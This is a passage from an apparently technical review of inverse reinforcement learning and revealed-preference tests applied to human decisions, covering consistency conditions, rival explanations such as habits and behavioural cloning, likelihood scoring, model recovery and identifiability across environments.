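$$\sum_x p_m(x\mid a)\,\bigl[r_m(x,b)-r_m(x,a)\bigr]\le 0 \qquad\text{for all } a, b, m$$

$$R_m(m)-z_m \;\ge\; R_m(l)-z_l \qquad\text{for all } l, m$$

In the first inequality, *x* is the patient's true condition, *a* is what the doctor did and *b* is anything else she could have done. *p*~m~(*x* | *a*) is the share of patients given decision *a* who had condition *x*. The inequality, called *no improving action switches* (NIAS), means that she could not have done better by replacing one decision with another every time she made it. If treating an uninfected patient is as bad as sending an infected one home, and only 40% of the patients she treated were infected, she violates NIAS because sending all the treated patients home would have been better.

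The second inequality, *no improving attention cycles* (NIAC), concerns how much evidence she gathered. *R*~m~(*l*) is the average payoff she would get in environment *m* if she made the best use of evidence as good as her decisions in environment *l* show she had. NIAC requires that, after subtracting the cost of evidence, she could not do better in one environment by searching as she did in another.

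These conditions were first worked out for someone who chooses how closely to attend before making a single decision. Krishnamurthy shows that they also apply to step-by-step search, because a rule for when to stop searching affects the analyst's data only through how well informed the doctor is when she stops.

*Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2014) gives an example of choices that fail the test. Someone has to guess which of two equally likely states is true. In task A, a correct guess pays 10 in one state and 20 in the other, and the person is right two-thirds of the time. In task B, a correct guess pays 10 in either state, and the person is right three-quarters of the time. The table gives the person's average earnings at each level of accuracy.

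| | Right 2/3 of the time | Right 3/4 of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Task A | 10.00 | 11.25 |
| Task B | 6.67 | 7.50 |

In task A the person gave up 1.25 by being less accurate, so the attention cost of the extra accuracy must be at least 1.25. In task B they chose the extra accuracy to gain 0.83, so its cost must be at most 0.83. No cost satisfies both conditions; equivalently, swapping the two levels of accuracy between the tasks would raise total earnings from 17.50 to 17.92 without changing the total cost of attention.

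Caplin and Dean prove that if the analyst knows the payoffs and how likely each state is, the two conditions are sufficient as well as necessary. Any data that satisfy them are consistent with someone who maximises payoff minus some cost of attention.

The conditions rule out much less behaviour when the payoffs are unknown. With a single environment, NIAC holds whatever the person does. Even with many environments, an analyst who can choose both the payoffs and the evidence costs could set all the payoffs equal and all the costs to zero, and every doctor would pass. Krishnamurthy excludes this trivial solution by requiring each inequality to hold by a minimum margin. A laboratory experiment that pays people known amounts is a stronger remedy, provided they care mainly about the money.

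### Allowing for noise

A single mistake in the records can make a consistent shopper look inconsistent. Krishnamurthy therefore relaxes Afriat's inequalities by adding an allowance *T* to the cost difference in each one, and finds the smallest *T* for which they have a solution. For the two trips, this *T* is £2, because each rejected basket was £2 cheaper than the one she bought.

The analyst then simulates the recording errors to estimate how often they would distort a cost comparison by that much. Suppose the errors in each recorded quantity of fruit are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of a quarter of a piece. They would distort at least one of the two comparisons by £2 or more about 1% of the time, so an analyst using a 5% threshold rejects utility maximisation. With a standard deviation of half a piece, this would happen 21% of the time, so the analyst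 doesn't reject utility maximisation.

This procedure wrongly rejects a true maximiser at most 5% of the time. If her real purchases satisfy Afriat's inequalities, the smallest *T* can't exceed the largest distortion the errors caused. *T* can therefore be large enough to reject her only when that distortion is in the top 5% of its distribution.

But the analyst has to know how large the errors are. That is reasonable when the errors come from a measuring instrument, as in Krishnamurthy's main example, where an observer measures a radar's settings imperfectly. When people choose in a laboratory, the records are usually exact and the noise comes from the people. An analyst who assumes enough of that noise will never reject the assumption that a person maximises a reward.

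When people gather evidence before deciding, the analyst also has to estimate their choice probabilities from a limited number of decisions. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Bayesian Stopping Time Problems* (Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, 2020) derives limits on how often such a test will wrongly reject or accept the assumption that people maximise a reward. Limits of this general kind can require a lot of data. For example, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard one, requires 738 decisions to guarantee with 95% confidence that a single estimated probability is within five percentage points of the truth.

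### What people did in experiments

Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, showed people a screen of red and blue balls and paid them according to how well their choice suited the number of red ones. There was no time limit, so anyone who found counting effortless could have got every answer right, but the participants generally did not.

In the experiment that varied the pay for a correct choice, 81% of participants showed no significant violation of either NIAS or NIAC. The pooled data also strongly supported both conditions. Dean and Neligh call this setting "admittedly undemanding". If both correct answers pay the same, people pass as long as they are right at least half the time and don't become less accurate when the pay goes up. Even someone who ignored the pay and always counted with the same care would pass.

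Other evidence suggests that most people do respond to pay. In *Estimating Information Cost Functions in Models of Rational Inattention*, Dewan and Neligh (2019) varied the rewards for simple perceptual tasks in small steps and found that most participants did better when the reward was larger.

Another of Dean and Neligh's experiments strongly rejected the rule that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. The rule holds in the soft-optimal formula with fixed values, because the existing options have to share the probability with the new one. It also holds in any model in which people choose the best option according to tastes that vary at random. Dean and Neligh added an option designed to make it worth finding out how many balls were red. Once people have found out, they may choose one of the old options more often when it is the right one.

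A reward function can still explain this result if the planner includes a cost of attention. But an analyst who had fitted the standard formula to those choices would have used a planner that the data contradict. Not every cost of attention fits the data either. Matějka and McKay derive a softmax-like formula from a cost measured by *Shannon entropy*, a standard measure of uncertainty. In that model, telling 51 red balls from 50 is no harder than telling 60 from 50 if the payoffs are the same, but Dean and Neligh's participants found it harder.

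Krishnamurthy reports that groups of YouTube users commented in a way consistent with maximising utility under costly attention. The users' payoffs had to be inferred, so this is weaker evidence than a pass in an experiment with known payments.

### Could random choice pass?

A high pass rate on a revealed-preference test is little evidence that people maximise if people who choose at random would pass as often. In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed a way to measure a test's *power*, its ability to detect people who aren't maximising. His method simulates random shoppers with the same budgets and counts how many fail.

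Suppose that a shopper facing the two fruit budgets can buy fractions of a fruit and is equally likely to pick any point on each budget line. They fail the test only if they buy fewer than 3⅓ apples when apples are cheap and fewer than 3⅓ pears when pears are cheap. Each has a probability of one third, so only one random shopper in nine fails. A pass rate of 89% among real shoppers would therefore be no better than chance.

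Fewer people who choose at random pass the test when each budget is repeated. If shoppers face each budget ten times, only about 3% of random shoppers pass. Prices also have to vary between budgets, because if only the amount to spend changes, nobody who spends it all can fail. Krishnamurthy gives an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the prices to reduce the share of non-maximisers who pass. It requires an assumption about how those non-maximisers choose, and a test that catches random shoppers may still miss people with a consistent habit.

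A demanding test creates the opposite problem, since anyone who makes occasional mistakes will eventually fail it. Economists therefore also measure how far someone is from passing. The table gives four of these measures and their values for the woman who bought fruit.

| Index | What it measures | Her score |
|---|---|---|
| Houtman–Maks | Largest share of her choices that are consistent with one another | 0.5 |
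| Afriat | Fraction to which every budget must shrink before the contradiction disappears | 0.8 |
| Varian | The same, with a separate fraction for each budget, averaged | 0.9 |
| Minimal cost | Smallest share of total spending tied up in comparisons that the analyst must ignore | 0.1 |

The Afriat index of 0.8 means the contradiction disappears if the analyst counts a basket as rejected only when it would have cost less than 80% of the budget. A perfectly consistent person scores 1 on the first three indices and 0 on the last.

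Random shoppers with these two budgets would average an Afriat index of 0.98, because most of them pass the test outright, so a score of 0.8 is below the random average. Even the most inconsistent purchases possible would score 0.5. Any report of an efficiency index therefore needs to include the score that random shoppers would get on the same budgets.

### Passing without a reward

Suppose a man always spends half his money on apples and half on pears because that is how his mother shopped, and he never compares one basket with another. At the first prices he buys 5 apples and 2½ pears, and at the second he buys 2½ apples and 5 pears. He will pass every test of this kind, however many budgets he faces, because his purchases are the same as those of someone who maximises the number of apples multiplied by the number of pears.

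The test with three arrangements of the hall has the same weakness. If the woman goes left on 80% of days out of habit, wherever the doors lead, a reward of ln 4 for choosing the left door fits all 300 days. More arrangements won't help, because the habit and that reward lead to the same behaviour in every one.

Passing means someone chooses *as if* they were maximising a reward. Caplin and Dean point out that their conditions are the same for many models of how people acquire information, including those in which people choose how closely to attend or search step by step. They compare this with Manzini and Mariotti's finding that a single condition on choices captures many apparently different ways that people with limited rationality choose.

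Agents other than people can also satisfy NIAS and NIAC. Krishnamurthy reports that image-recognition networks do so in many cases, although engineers trained them to label pictures, not to weigh the value of a correct label against the effort of looking.

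## Does a reward-based model beat rival accounts of the same choices?

Consistency tests can't distinguish the man who splits his fruit money evenly out of habit from someone who maximises a reward. To compare these explanations, analysts can model the habit, fit that model and a reward-based model to the same choices, and check which one predicts new choices better.

### The rivals

The woman crossing her living room could be following any of several procedures that need no reward function.

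- With a *habit*, she does whatever she has usually done at this spot, regardless of what it brought her.
- With a *cue-based heuristic*, she responds to one or two visible features of the room, for example by heading for the nearest toy.
- With *if-then rules*, she checks several conditions in order. If there is a puddle ahead, she goes round it; otherwise, if a toy is within two steps, she picks it up; otherwise she follows the wall.
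- With a *learning rule*, her behaviour changes with experience. Under win-stay lose-shift, she repeats yesterday's route if she found a toy on it and switches if she didn't.

Behavioural cloning predicts a person's choices by generalising from similar situations, usually with a neural network. It is also a rival to the reward model, although it isn't a theory of how the person decides. If cloning predicts the choices much better than a reward model does, they contain a pattern that the reward model doesn't capture.

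The analyst has to restrict the reward function, for instance to a few features, because the log-probability reward would always tie with cloning.

Analysts don't have to guess the if-then rules, because *rule induction* algorithms can search for them. A common one builds a decision tree:

1. Put all the recorded choices in one group.
2. Try many yes-or-no questions about the situation, such as "is there a toy within two steps?", and split the group by the question that best separates the left turns from the right turns.
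3. Do the same within each new group.
4. Remove any question that doesn't improve predictions of choices kept out of the search.

Each path through the finished tree is an if-then rule, but the woman may be using a different rule. If the toys usually lie near the left-hand wall, the tree could contain a rule about toys when she is really following the wall.

### Scoring a prediction

The usual score is the *negative log-likelihood*. For each choice, the analyst takes the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the person did and reverses the sign, then averages the results over all choices. Lower is better, and a model that gave every actual choice a probability of 1 would score 0.

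Suppose the woman goes left on 80% of mornings. A model that gives left a probability of 80% scores 0.22 when she goes left and 1.61 when she goes right, for an average of 0.50. A coin toss scores 0.69. A model that gives left a probability of 99.9% averages 1.38, twice as bad as the coin toss, because it gives a probability of only 0.1% to the turn she takes on one morning in five. If the analyst counted only how often each model's most probable action was correct, the 80% and 99.9% models would tie.

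The analyst should compute the score on *held-out* choices, which were not used to fit the models. Otherwise a flexible model could score best by fitting noise in the data.

Many IRL studies compare a new IRL method only with older ones, so a reward-based model wins whatever the people were doing. If the woman strictly alternates between routes, the best reward model with no memory of yesterday scores 0.69, while the rule "do the opposite of yesterday", applied with 99% confidence, scores 0.01. Comparing only memoryless reward models would never reveal this rule.

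Even the large routing studies leave this question mostly open. The Google Maps team beat a baseline that was itself a planner with a reward function, whose weights engineers had set by hand. The result therefore shows that fitted weights predict better than hand-set ones, but not whether drivers weigh up routes or follow something simpler, such as the road signs. Kim and colleagues note that in the Google Maps work a planner looking ten steps ahead predicted routes at least as well as one with no limit, so the comparison gave no reason to think that drivers plan all the way to their destination.

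### Two road tasks with outside rivals

Kim and colleagues compared their IRL method with rivals that have no reward function, using two tasks. In the pedestrian task, 52 people steered a figure across roads through moving traffic. They had 30 seconds per attempt, earned points for progress and for finishing early, and lost points for collisions. In the highway task, which used data from an earlier study, 47 people drove along a three-lane road and tried to overtake every other car. Their score rose with the square of their speed, and 72% of their drives ended in a crash. Both tasks offered five actions at each step, including doing nothing.

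All the pedestrians attempted the same 40 maps, and all the drivers attempted the same 22 traffic scenarios. Before any evaluation, the researchers chose 8 maps and 4 scenarios to hold out, and they fitted separate models to each person's attempts at the rest.

Their method builds on *adversarial IRL*, which learns a reward by trying to tell real behaviour from simulated behaviour:

1. Simulated walkers move through the task, and a program called a discriminator learns to distinguish their steps from the person's.
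2. The discriminator contains a reward function, which comes to give higher values to steps that look like the person's.
3. The walkers train on this reward, and the process repeats.
4. When training ends, a small network called a *router* learns how much weight to give each walker in each situation. The final prediction is the weighted average of the walkers' predictions.

Standard adversarial IRL has one walker, no router and no limit on how far ahead it adds up rewards. The new method has four walkers that share one reward function but add up rewards over different numbers of steps. These are 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps in the pedestrian task, and 12 to 24 steps (2.4 to 4.8 seconds) on the highway. Each walker learns to estimate the value beyond its last counted step, so the step count doesn't strictly limit its foresight. If those estimates were exact, the number of counted steps would make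 no difference on average.

The two outside rivals were cloning and a heuristic based on *time to collision*, the time until two vehicles, or a vehicle and a pedestrian, would meet if neither changed speed. The table gives held-out scores averaged over training runs. The rows for even guessing and fixed frequencies are simple calculations. Even guessing gives each of the five actions a probability of one fifth. Fixed frequencies use the overall rates that Kim and colleagues report for the most common actions, regardless of the situation.

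| Model | Pedestrian, score | Pedestrian, favourite action correct | Highway, score | Highway, favourite action correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 15.67 | 55% | 4.42 | 63% |
| One walker with limited foresight | 2.11 | 61% | 2.68 | 65% |
| New model | 1.58 | 65% | 1.51 | 72% |
| Even guessing | 1.61 | 20% | 1.61 | 20% |
| Fixed frequencies | 1.27 | 41% | 0.77 | 79% |
| Time-to-collision heuristic | 1.17 | 49% | 0.67 | 79% |
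| Behavioural cloning | 0.95 | 69% | 0.62 | 79% |

The new model is clearly the best of the reward-based models, but the standard one is easy to beat. Its score of 15.67 means that it gave people's actual choices a typical probability of about one in six million. The action it rated most likely was correct more than half the time, so when it was wrong, it must often have given almost all the probability to wrong actions.

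Much of the improvement seems to come from making the predictions less extreme. On the highway, a single walker with limited foresight scored 2.68. Averaging the four walkers with equal weights lowered the score to about 1.56, and letting the router adjust the weights to the situation lowered it to about 1.47 in the same two training runs. The router helped for 43 of the 47 drivers, so the situation matters, but adjusting for it helped much less than averaging did.

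The rewards differed much less between methods than the scores did. The rewards learned by the standard and new methods had an average correlation of 0.75 in the pedestrian task and 0.86 on the highway. Since fairly similar reward functions produced scores of 15.67 and 1.58, the score mostly tests the parts of the model other than the reward.

The new model does badly against the outside rivals on this measure. Cloning scored better for all 52 pedestrians. The highway heuristic beat a reward-based model with 14,101 adjustable numbers. The heuristic has only 43, made up of three thresholds and the probability of each action in each of eight kinds of situation. The new model also did worse than fixed frequencies in both tasks. Drivers did nothing 79% of the time, so always predicting "nothing" would have been correct more often than the new model and as often as cloning.

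### When the models act for themselves

The ranking changes when each model has to simulate the whole road crossing. To score single steps, the researchers give the model a situation the person reached and have it predict what the person did next. In a *rollout*, the model's own actions determine the next situation, so small errors can accumulate.

People crossed safely in 52% of their held-out attempts, and the heuristic hardly ever did. It waited and walked about as often as people did, but it didn't wait at the right moments. Cloning succeeded 14 percentage points less often than people when it drew its actions at random, but 7.5 points more often when it always took its most probable action. The new model succeeded 8 points more often than people. On the highway, the new model's crash rate differed from each driver's by 17 points on average, compared with 26 for cloning and 27 for the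 heuristic. Standard adversarial IRL came closest, at 16 points, although it predicts single steps badly.

These results favour the reward-based models, with two reservations. First, each pedestrian made only eight held-out attempts, so even a model with exactly the right success rate would appear to miss by about 12 points. The new model missed by 18 and cloning by 19, and Kim and colleagues do not interpret such gaps as differences between models. Second, they gave the walkers in every adversarial IRL model, but not in the cloning model, an extra reward at the end of each practice attempt, such as −50 for a highway crash. That reward was not inferred from human choices, and it may account for some of the walkers' skill at staying alive.

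### Does cloning have an unfair advantage?

Part of the gap between cloning and adversarial IRL arises because cloning was trained to minimise negative log-likelihood, the same quantity reported in the table, while adversarial IRL was trained to fool a discriminator. Even so, the result doesn't support the reward account. Cloning's training didn't guarantee that it would win on held-out maps, where its score in one training run was 0.94, worse than its 0.74 on the maps used for training. In the pedestrian task, cloning also matched how often people took each action more closely than the new model did, although it wasn't trained to match those frequencies. The new model's router was also trained to minimise negative log-likelihood.

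A fairer comparison would fit the reward by maximum likelihood too. Maximum-entropy IRL does this when its assumptions hold, though it is harder to compute in a task with 113 numbers describing each situation.

The reply hardly matters for the *predictive claim*, because someone who only wants to forecast the next step should use cloning regardless of why it works.

The *structural claim* is harder to judge from these data. The held-out maps had the same rules and payoffs as the others, so nobody tested a change in either. If the penalty for a collision doubled, a reward model could predict behavior immediately, while cloning would need new recordings. That prediction might be wrong, and Kim and colleagues say they don't treat their learned reward as the true one or apply it to environments that work differently. The reward model's loss to cloning under unchanged conditions therefore doesn't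 refute the structural claim, though its better performance than other IRL methods is only weak support.

For the *process claim*, cloning's lead shows that people's choices contain regularities the new model misses. The cause could be the planner, the training method or the idea that people use a reward at all. The heuristic can't fully explain what people do either, since someone who used it would almost never reach the other side.

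### Lane changes on real motorways

A likelihood score can also hide failures that are obvious when the model acts. In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, researchers at Delft University of Technology reproduced a driver model that another team had used in a controller for self-driving cars. The model's reward function had four features, for keeping to a preferred speed, staying in the middle of a lane, staying on the road and avoiding other cars.

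The researchers fitted a separate set of weights to each of 5,581 changes to the left-hand lane in drone recordings of German motorways. The fitting failed for 2,302 of them, in most cases apparently because the algorithm tried weights that rewarded drivers for departing from their preferred speed. The researchers then simulated the other 3,279 drivers in the same scenes, using their fitted weights and giving them perfect knowledge of where every other car would go.

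| What the fitted driver did | Share of 3,279 |
|---|---|
| Changed lane, as the human had | 40.2% |
| Collided with another vehicle | 26.7% |
| Stayed in lane | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 15.0% |

When failed fits are included, the model reproduced the human's lane change in fewer than a quarter of the original cases. When it did change lanes, it left a smaller safety margin than the humans did, with an average gap to the vehicle in front of 0.85 seconds of driving time, compared with 1.05 seconds.

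Many of the collisions happen because the reward function puts a danger zone of fixed size around each car. A driver who pulls into a busy lane has to enter one of these zones, and the model can fit this behavior only if collisions have a low weight. In the same scene, the fitted driver still gains nothing in the next moment by entering the zone, so it stays in its lane. It then hits the vehicle ahead, because collisions now carry only a small penalty. The researchers conclude that fitting made the effects of poorly chosen features worse.

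This is good evidence against that combination of reward function and planner, because the test scenes were also used for fitting, but it is weaker evidence against reward-based models in general. The planner looked only 0.2 seconds ahead, so it could never account for the benefit of overtaking a lorry further up the road. The researchers also tested no rival account, and they selected scenes in which the driver moved left, so the rule "always move left" would have been right every time.

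### Risk-taking and cooperation

Some studies report a predictive score with nothing to compare it to. *Modeling and Interpreting Real-world Human Risk Decision Making with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2019) applied maximum-entropy IRL to 23 students playing a balloon game. Each pump added 10 points, but the balloon could burst on any pump up to the 128th, and a burst wiped out that balloon's points. Stopping after about 64 pumps would have earned the most on average, but the students averaged 29 pumps.

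The researchers divided the students into a risk-prone and a risk-averse group by how often they pumped, then fitted weights for 11 features to half the data from each group. On the other half, the average log-likelihood (higher is better) was −0.89 for the risk-prone group and −1.40 for the risk-averse group. The model therefore predicted the risk-prone group better, but we can't tell from these scores whether it predicted either group well. A rule such as "stop at about 30 pumps, and a few earlier after a burst" might have done as well or better. Liu and colleagues leave comparisons with other machine-learning models to future work and say they were looking for the most reasonable explanation of the data, not the highest accuracy.

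Several of the reward function's features record where the last three balloons burst or where the student stopped, so the function can imitate a learning rule. If a student avoids the pump number at which the last balloon burst, the fitted reward will include a penalty for that number, although the student may only be following lose-shift, the rule of changing a choice after a loss. An analyst could test this by fitting lose-shift directly and checking whether the reward function predicts anything more.

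Hausladen, Schubert and Engel's *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies *public goods games*, using 50,390 observations of 2,938 people. For example, four players might each receive 20 coins and decide how many to put in a shared pot, which pays every player 0.4 coins for each coin in it. Each coin contributed earns the group 1.6 coins but leaves the contributor 0.6 coins worse off. Contributions usually start well above zero and decline over the rounds.

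Earlier researchers sorted players into types, such as free riders, who give nothing, and conditional cooperators, who give more when others do. They used several statistical methods, including decision trees, but usually had some players left over, whom they labelled "other" or "confused". Hausladen and colleagues instead model each player as switching between a few hidden intentions, each with its own reward function, and report that this explains much of what had looked like noise.

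People plausibly change their aims during a game, but a model that allows this can fit many different patterns of choice. Suppose a player contributes 20, 0, 20 and 0 coins in four rounds. A model in which the player alternates between generous and selfish intentions fits perfectly. So does the rule "give what the others gave last round", if the others gave 0, 20 and 0 in the first three rounds. To choose between them, the analyst should predict each round before using it in the fit, and compare the switching model's predictions with those of that rule, a model of learning from payoffs, and a model in which people make mistakes that fade with practice.

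### Can a better predictor be a worse explanation?

Even if a model predicts held-out choices better than its rivals in a fair comparison, it may reveal little about how people make those choices. Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, tested this with simulated players whose decision rules he had written and therefore knew.

In one task, simulated players repeatedly chose among four slot machines whose average payouts drifted. The players learned each machine's value from its payouts, and they also tended to repeat or avoid their last choice. The strength of this tendency varied between conditions. Xie trained several neural networks, including the large language model LLaMA, to predict the players' choices. He also fitted a simple learning rule that moves a machine's estimated value part of the way towards its latest payout.

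He then ran an *ablation*, which removes or replaces part of a model's input to see how much the model relies on it. He kept each player's past choices but replaced their past payouts with another player's. For players who relied only on payouts, the true decision rule's score worsened from 0.36 to 2.42, while LLaMA's worsened only from 0.39 to 0.59. A researcher who used only LLaMA could wrongly conclude that payouts hardly mattered to these players.

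LLaMA could still predict choices when given the wrong payouts because past choices partly reveal past payouts. Someone who has chosen the third machine six times in a row has probably been winning on it. When Xie trained LLaMA without any payouts, it still scored 0.48 (lower is better), far better than the 1.39 for giving each machine equal odds.

The simple learning rule scored 0.56 on prediction, worse than LLaMA, but when the payouts changed, its predictions changed more like those of the true rule. By Xie's measure, its error in this respect was 0.41, against 0.54 for LLaMA. In a second task, with payouts spread over a grid of squares, LLaMA both predicted better and responded to changed payouts more like the true rule, so better predictors don't always explain worse. Xie trained LLaMA only once per condition, which makes the exact figures uncertain, but a single clear case is enough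 to show that good prediction doesn't guarantee that a model will respond to changed payouts as the true rule does.

Either cloning or IRL could predict choices better for reasons that reveal little about how people decide. Cloning could pick up traces of people's goals in the situations they reach, without depending on those goals as people do. A reward model could do well because its features happen to track a habit.

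### Parameter and model recovery

Before interpreting a fitted model, analysts should check that their method would find the right answer if the model were true. One such check is parameter recovery, which Rothkopf and Ballard carried out with their simulated walkers. In a study of people, each simulated data set should come from the task the participants did and contain only as many choices as a real participant made.

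Suppose the toy weight is 1.39, so that the simulated woman goes left on 80% of mornings. In 20 mornings she will usually go left between 12 and 19 times, which gives fitted weights from 0.41 to 2.94. In 400 mornings the range narrows to about 1.15 to 1.66. An analyst with 20 mornings per person could easily mistake chance variation for a difference in how much two people want toys.

Kim and colleagues ran this check on the router, with the walkers held fixed. In the pedestrian task, they recovered the change in a person's foresight near a vehicle well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the true and refitted values. The correlation was only 0.59 for a measure of how much foresight varied between situations. They also simulated people whose foresight did not depend on the situation, so this measure should have been zero. Its median was 0.25, more than half of the 0.43 found for the routers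 fitted to real people. They did not check whether the whole procedure would recover a known reward function.

Parameter recovery can fail even when the analyst knows the right kind of model. In Xie's slot-machine task, 85% to 97% of the simulated players in each condition had several parameter settings that fitted exactly equally well.

*Model recovery* tests whether the comparison between models can be trusted. The analyst simulates data from each model, fits every model to every data set, and counts how often each one is selected. The numbers in this table are invented.

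| Source of the data | Reward model wins | Heuristic wins |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 100 data sets | 90 | 10 |
| Heuristic, 100 data sets | 40 | 60 |

A win for the reward model is less reliable than the 90% in the top row suggests, because that model also wins on 40 of the heuristic's data sets. This may be because a steeply discounted reward for toys can produce much the same behavior as heading for the nearest one. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, a win for the reward model makes it 90/(90 + 40), or 69%, likely. A win for the heuristic is more informative, making the heuristic 60/(60 + 10), or 86%, likely.

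The analyst can improve the comparison before involving any people, for example by choosing room layouts in which the two models disagree more often. If a new layout reduced the 40 mistaken wins to 5, a win would make the reward model 95% likely. These percentages assume that one of the two models is true. If the woman is following the wall, both are false, but either could still win.

### Rock, paper, scissors

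Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues (2026), in *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*, show how researchers can check recovery before comparing models. They studied 553 people playing versions of rock-paper-scissors. A player who expects an opponent to repeat paper should play scissors, but an opponent who foresees this will play rock. The researchers wanted to know whether people work out how many such steps their opponent is taking and adjust.

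Their account had to start from an assumption about how people expect an unsophisticated opponent to behave. The candidates were learning rules that track how often the opponent plays each action, which actions have paid off, or both. The researchers first simulated data from the candidates to see which ones the analysis could tell apart. They then compared the rules on real data, where tracking the frequency of actions clearly performed best.

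They next compared their full model of adjusting to an opponent with reinforcement learning and several other rivals, and the full model performed best for both human and artificial opponents. The recovery check, which they report after the comparison this time, supports this result because it sometimes failed to tell the rivals apart but almost always distinguished them from the full model.

The researchers also simulated games from each fitted model and compared them with real ones. Within each block of 40 rounds, people increasingly played the best response to that particular opponent. Only the full model's simulated games showed the same gradual improvement. This check is useful because a model can have the highest likelihood of those compared and still describe behavior badly. For the woman in the living room, the equivalent would be to simulate whole crossings and compare their length,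 number of toys and hesitations near puddles with those of the real crossings.

People also differ, so a single model fitted to everyone can describe nobody. If half the group always goes left and the other half always goes right, such a model predicts an even split. Buergi and colleagues used a comparison that allows different people to follow different models and estimates the probability that a given model is the most common. For the full model, that probability was practically 1. Because it can be that high even when a large minority follows another model, researchers should also report how many individuals each model describes best. Players differed within the full model too. About 78% correctly identified how many steps their opponents were taking, but some needed many more rounds than others.

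### Fixing the contest in advance

Researchers' choices can tilt a comparison between models, and Kim and colleagues report how much one choice, the length of the router's training, mattered in the pedestrian task. The new model's held-out score ranged from 1.50 to 2.20 depending on training length, where lower is better. At 2.20, it would have predicted worse than one of its own walkers acting alone. Longer training also strengthened some of the correlations with questionnaires, even as the predictions got worse. Kim and colleagues used only the training maps to choose the training length, but they based the choice partly on how consistent the foresight measures were across training runs, not only on how well the model predicted.

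*Preregistration* limits this freedom. Before collecting or opening the data, researchers register a dated plan publicly. For an IRL study, the plan should list the reward features, the planner, the rivals, the rule for ending training, the held-out choices and the score. It should also state which result would count against the reward account, such as the nearest-toy rule outscoring the reward model for more than half of the participants. The plan should also include the recovery simulations, because they need no human data and show in advance whether that result would be informative.

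Researchers already take some of these precautions without a registry. Xie fixed the trained models, the choices to be scored and the main ablation before looking at the test results. The Delft researchers, by contrast, set the size of the danger zone by trying several values on the first 15 lane changes and favouring those that produced acceptable driving. That is a reasonable way to build a model, but those lane changes shouldn't count as evidence for it.

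A plan can still include a weak rival model. It is safest to have someone who believes in the heuristic write that model, with the same training data and as much time to tune it as the IRL team has for the reward function.

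## Which experiments separate the right reward function from its rivals?

If a reward function and a habit predict the same turn in every room the analyst has recorded, no scoring rule will tell them apart. An experimenter can learn more by making a change after which the two predict different behavior, such as changing the reward for reaching an object or where a route leads.

### Paying people known amounts

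Checking a recovered reward is hard because nobody knows the true one. Experimental economists avoid this problem by supplying the reward themselves. Smith (1976), in *Experimental economics*, started from the premise that the choices of suitably motivated people in a laboratory can help develop and test theories of the wider economy. The experimenter motivates them by paying them according to what they do, assuming they prefer more money to less. Such a payoff is an *induced reward*.

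To test IRL, an experimenter could scatter objects of three colours around a virtual room and pay participants 1, 2 or 4 points for each object, depending on its colour. The points convert into cash. Participants learn what each colour pays, but the analyst must infer a weight for each colour from their movements alone. The experimenter changes which colour pays what from one participant to the next, so the analyst can distinguish a general fondness for blue from an interest in money. An analyst who guessed would match all three colours to their payoffs for about one participant in six.

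Getting the order of the weights right is still an easy test, as it was with instructed strategies, because almost anyone collects more of the objects that earn more points. The spacing of the weights is a harder test. Suppose each point is worth 0.5 to a participant and nothing else matters to her. The weights for objects that earn 1, 2 and 4 points should then be 0.5, 1 and 2. If she also gets 0.4 from collecting any object, because she enjoys it or likes the novelty, the weights should be 0.9, 1.4 and 2.4. In both cases, the weight rises twice as much from 2 points to 4 as it does from 1 to 2.

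This check requires objects with different payoffs. If every object were worth 1 point and the recovered weight were 0.9, the analyst couldn't tell whether the participant wanted the point that much or would have collected most of the objects for no points. Effort can also distort the weight, but in the opposite direction, because stopping to pick up an object may require a fixed amount of effort regardless of how many points it is worth.

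Equal steps between the fitted weights would count against the reward account. Suppose she only ranks the colours, and picks the higher-ranked of any two 80% of the time, however much their points differ. If each pair comes up equally often, soft-optimal fitting returns weights with equal gaps of about 0.97. Weights that flatten at the top are more ambiguous, because the fourth point may matter less to her than the first, though that is unlikely when the sums are small. All three payoffs should appear in the same room, because in separate sessions people might concentrate harder when more was at stake, which would stretch the weights for reasons unrelated to what they want.

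The experimenter can test the structural claim by changing the payoffs after the fitting. If the participant values an object at 0.4 plus 0.5 per point, a colour that rises from 1 point to 6 should immediately have a weight of 3.4 in her choices. Success would show that the method recovers the trade-offs people make when money is the main motive, but not whether they have stable trade-offs when nobody is paying them.

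### Learning in two environments, predicting a third

The alternative is to leave the payoffs alone and change where actions lead. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out when two environments are enough to determine a reward function. They assume that the analyst knows the soft-optimal policy in both, that the reward is the same in both, and that the transitions or the discount factor differ. The difference is large enough if the equation

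$$w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,w(s')=\tilde w(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde p(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s')$$

can hold for every state and action only when *w* or \(\tilde w\) gives the same number to every state. The symbols with a tilde belong to the second environment. Under this condition, either no reward function fits both policies, or exactly one does, up to an added constant.

*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the equation in terms of potential-based shaping. Each side is the negative of the change that a scheme of deposits makes to the reward. If one scheme in the first environment and another in the second change the reward in the same way, the altered reward fits both policies as well as the true reward does, and the analyst can't tell which reward is the true one. In the hall with two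 doors, swapping the rooms removes the schemes that had made the room reward and the left-door reward equivalent.

The condition is hard to check directly, but Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation. The unknowns are the long-run values of all the states in each environment, because the reward follows from them. Each action in each state supplies one linear equation. The reward is determined up to a constant if and only if the matrix of coefficients has rank 2|*S*| − 1, meaning that 2|*S*| − 1 of the equations are independent. For a room of 100 squares the rank has to be 199, and an experimenter can compute it before recruiting anyone.

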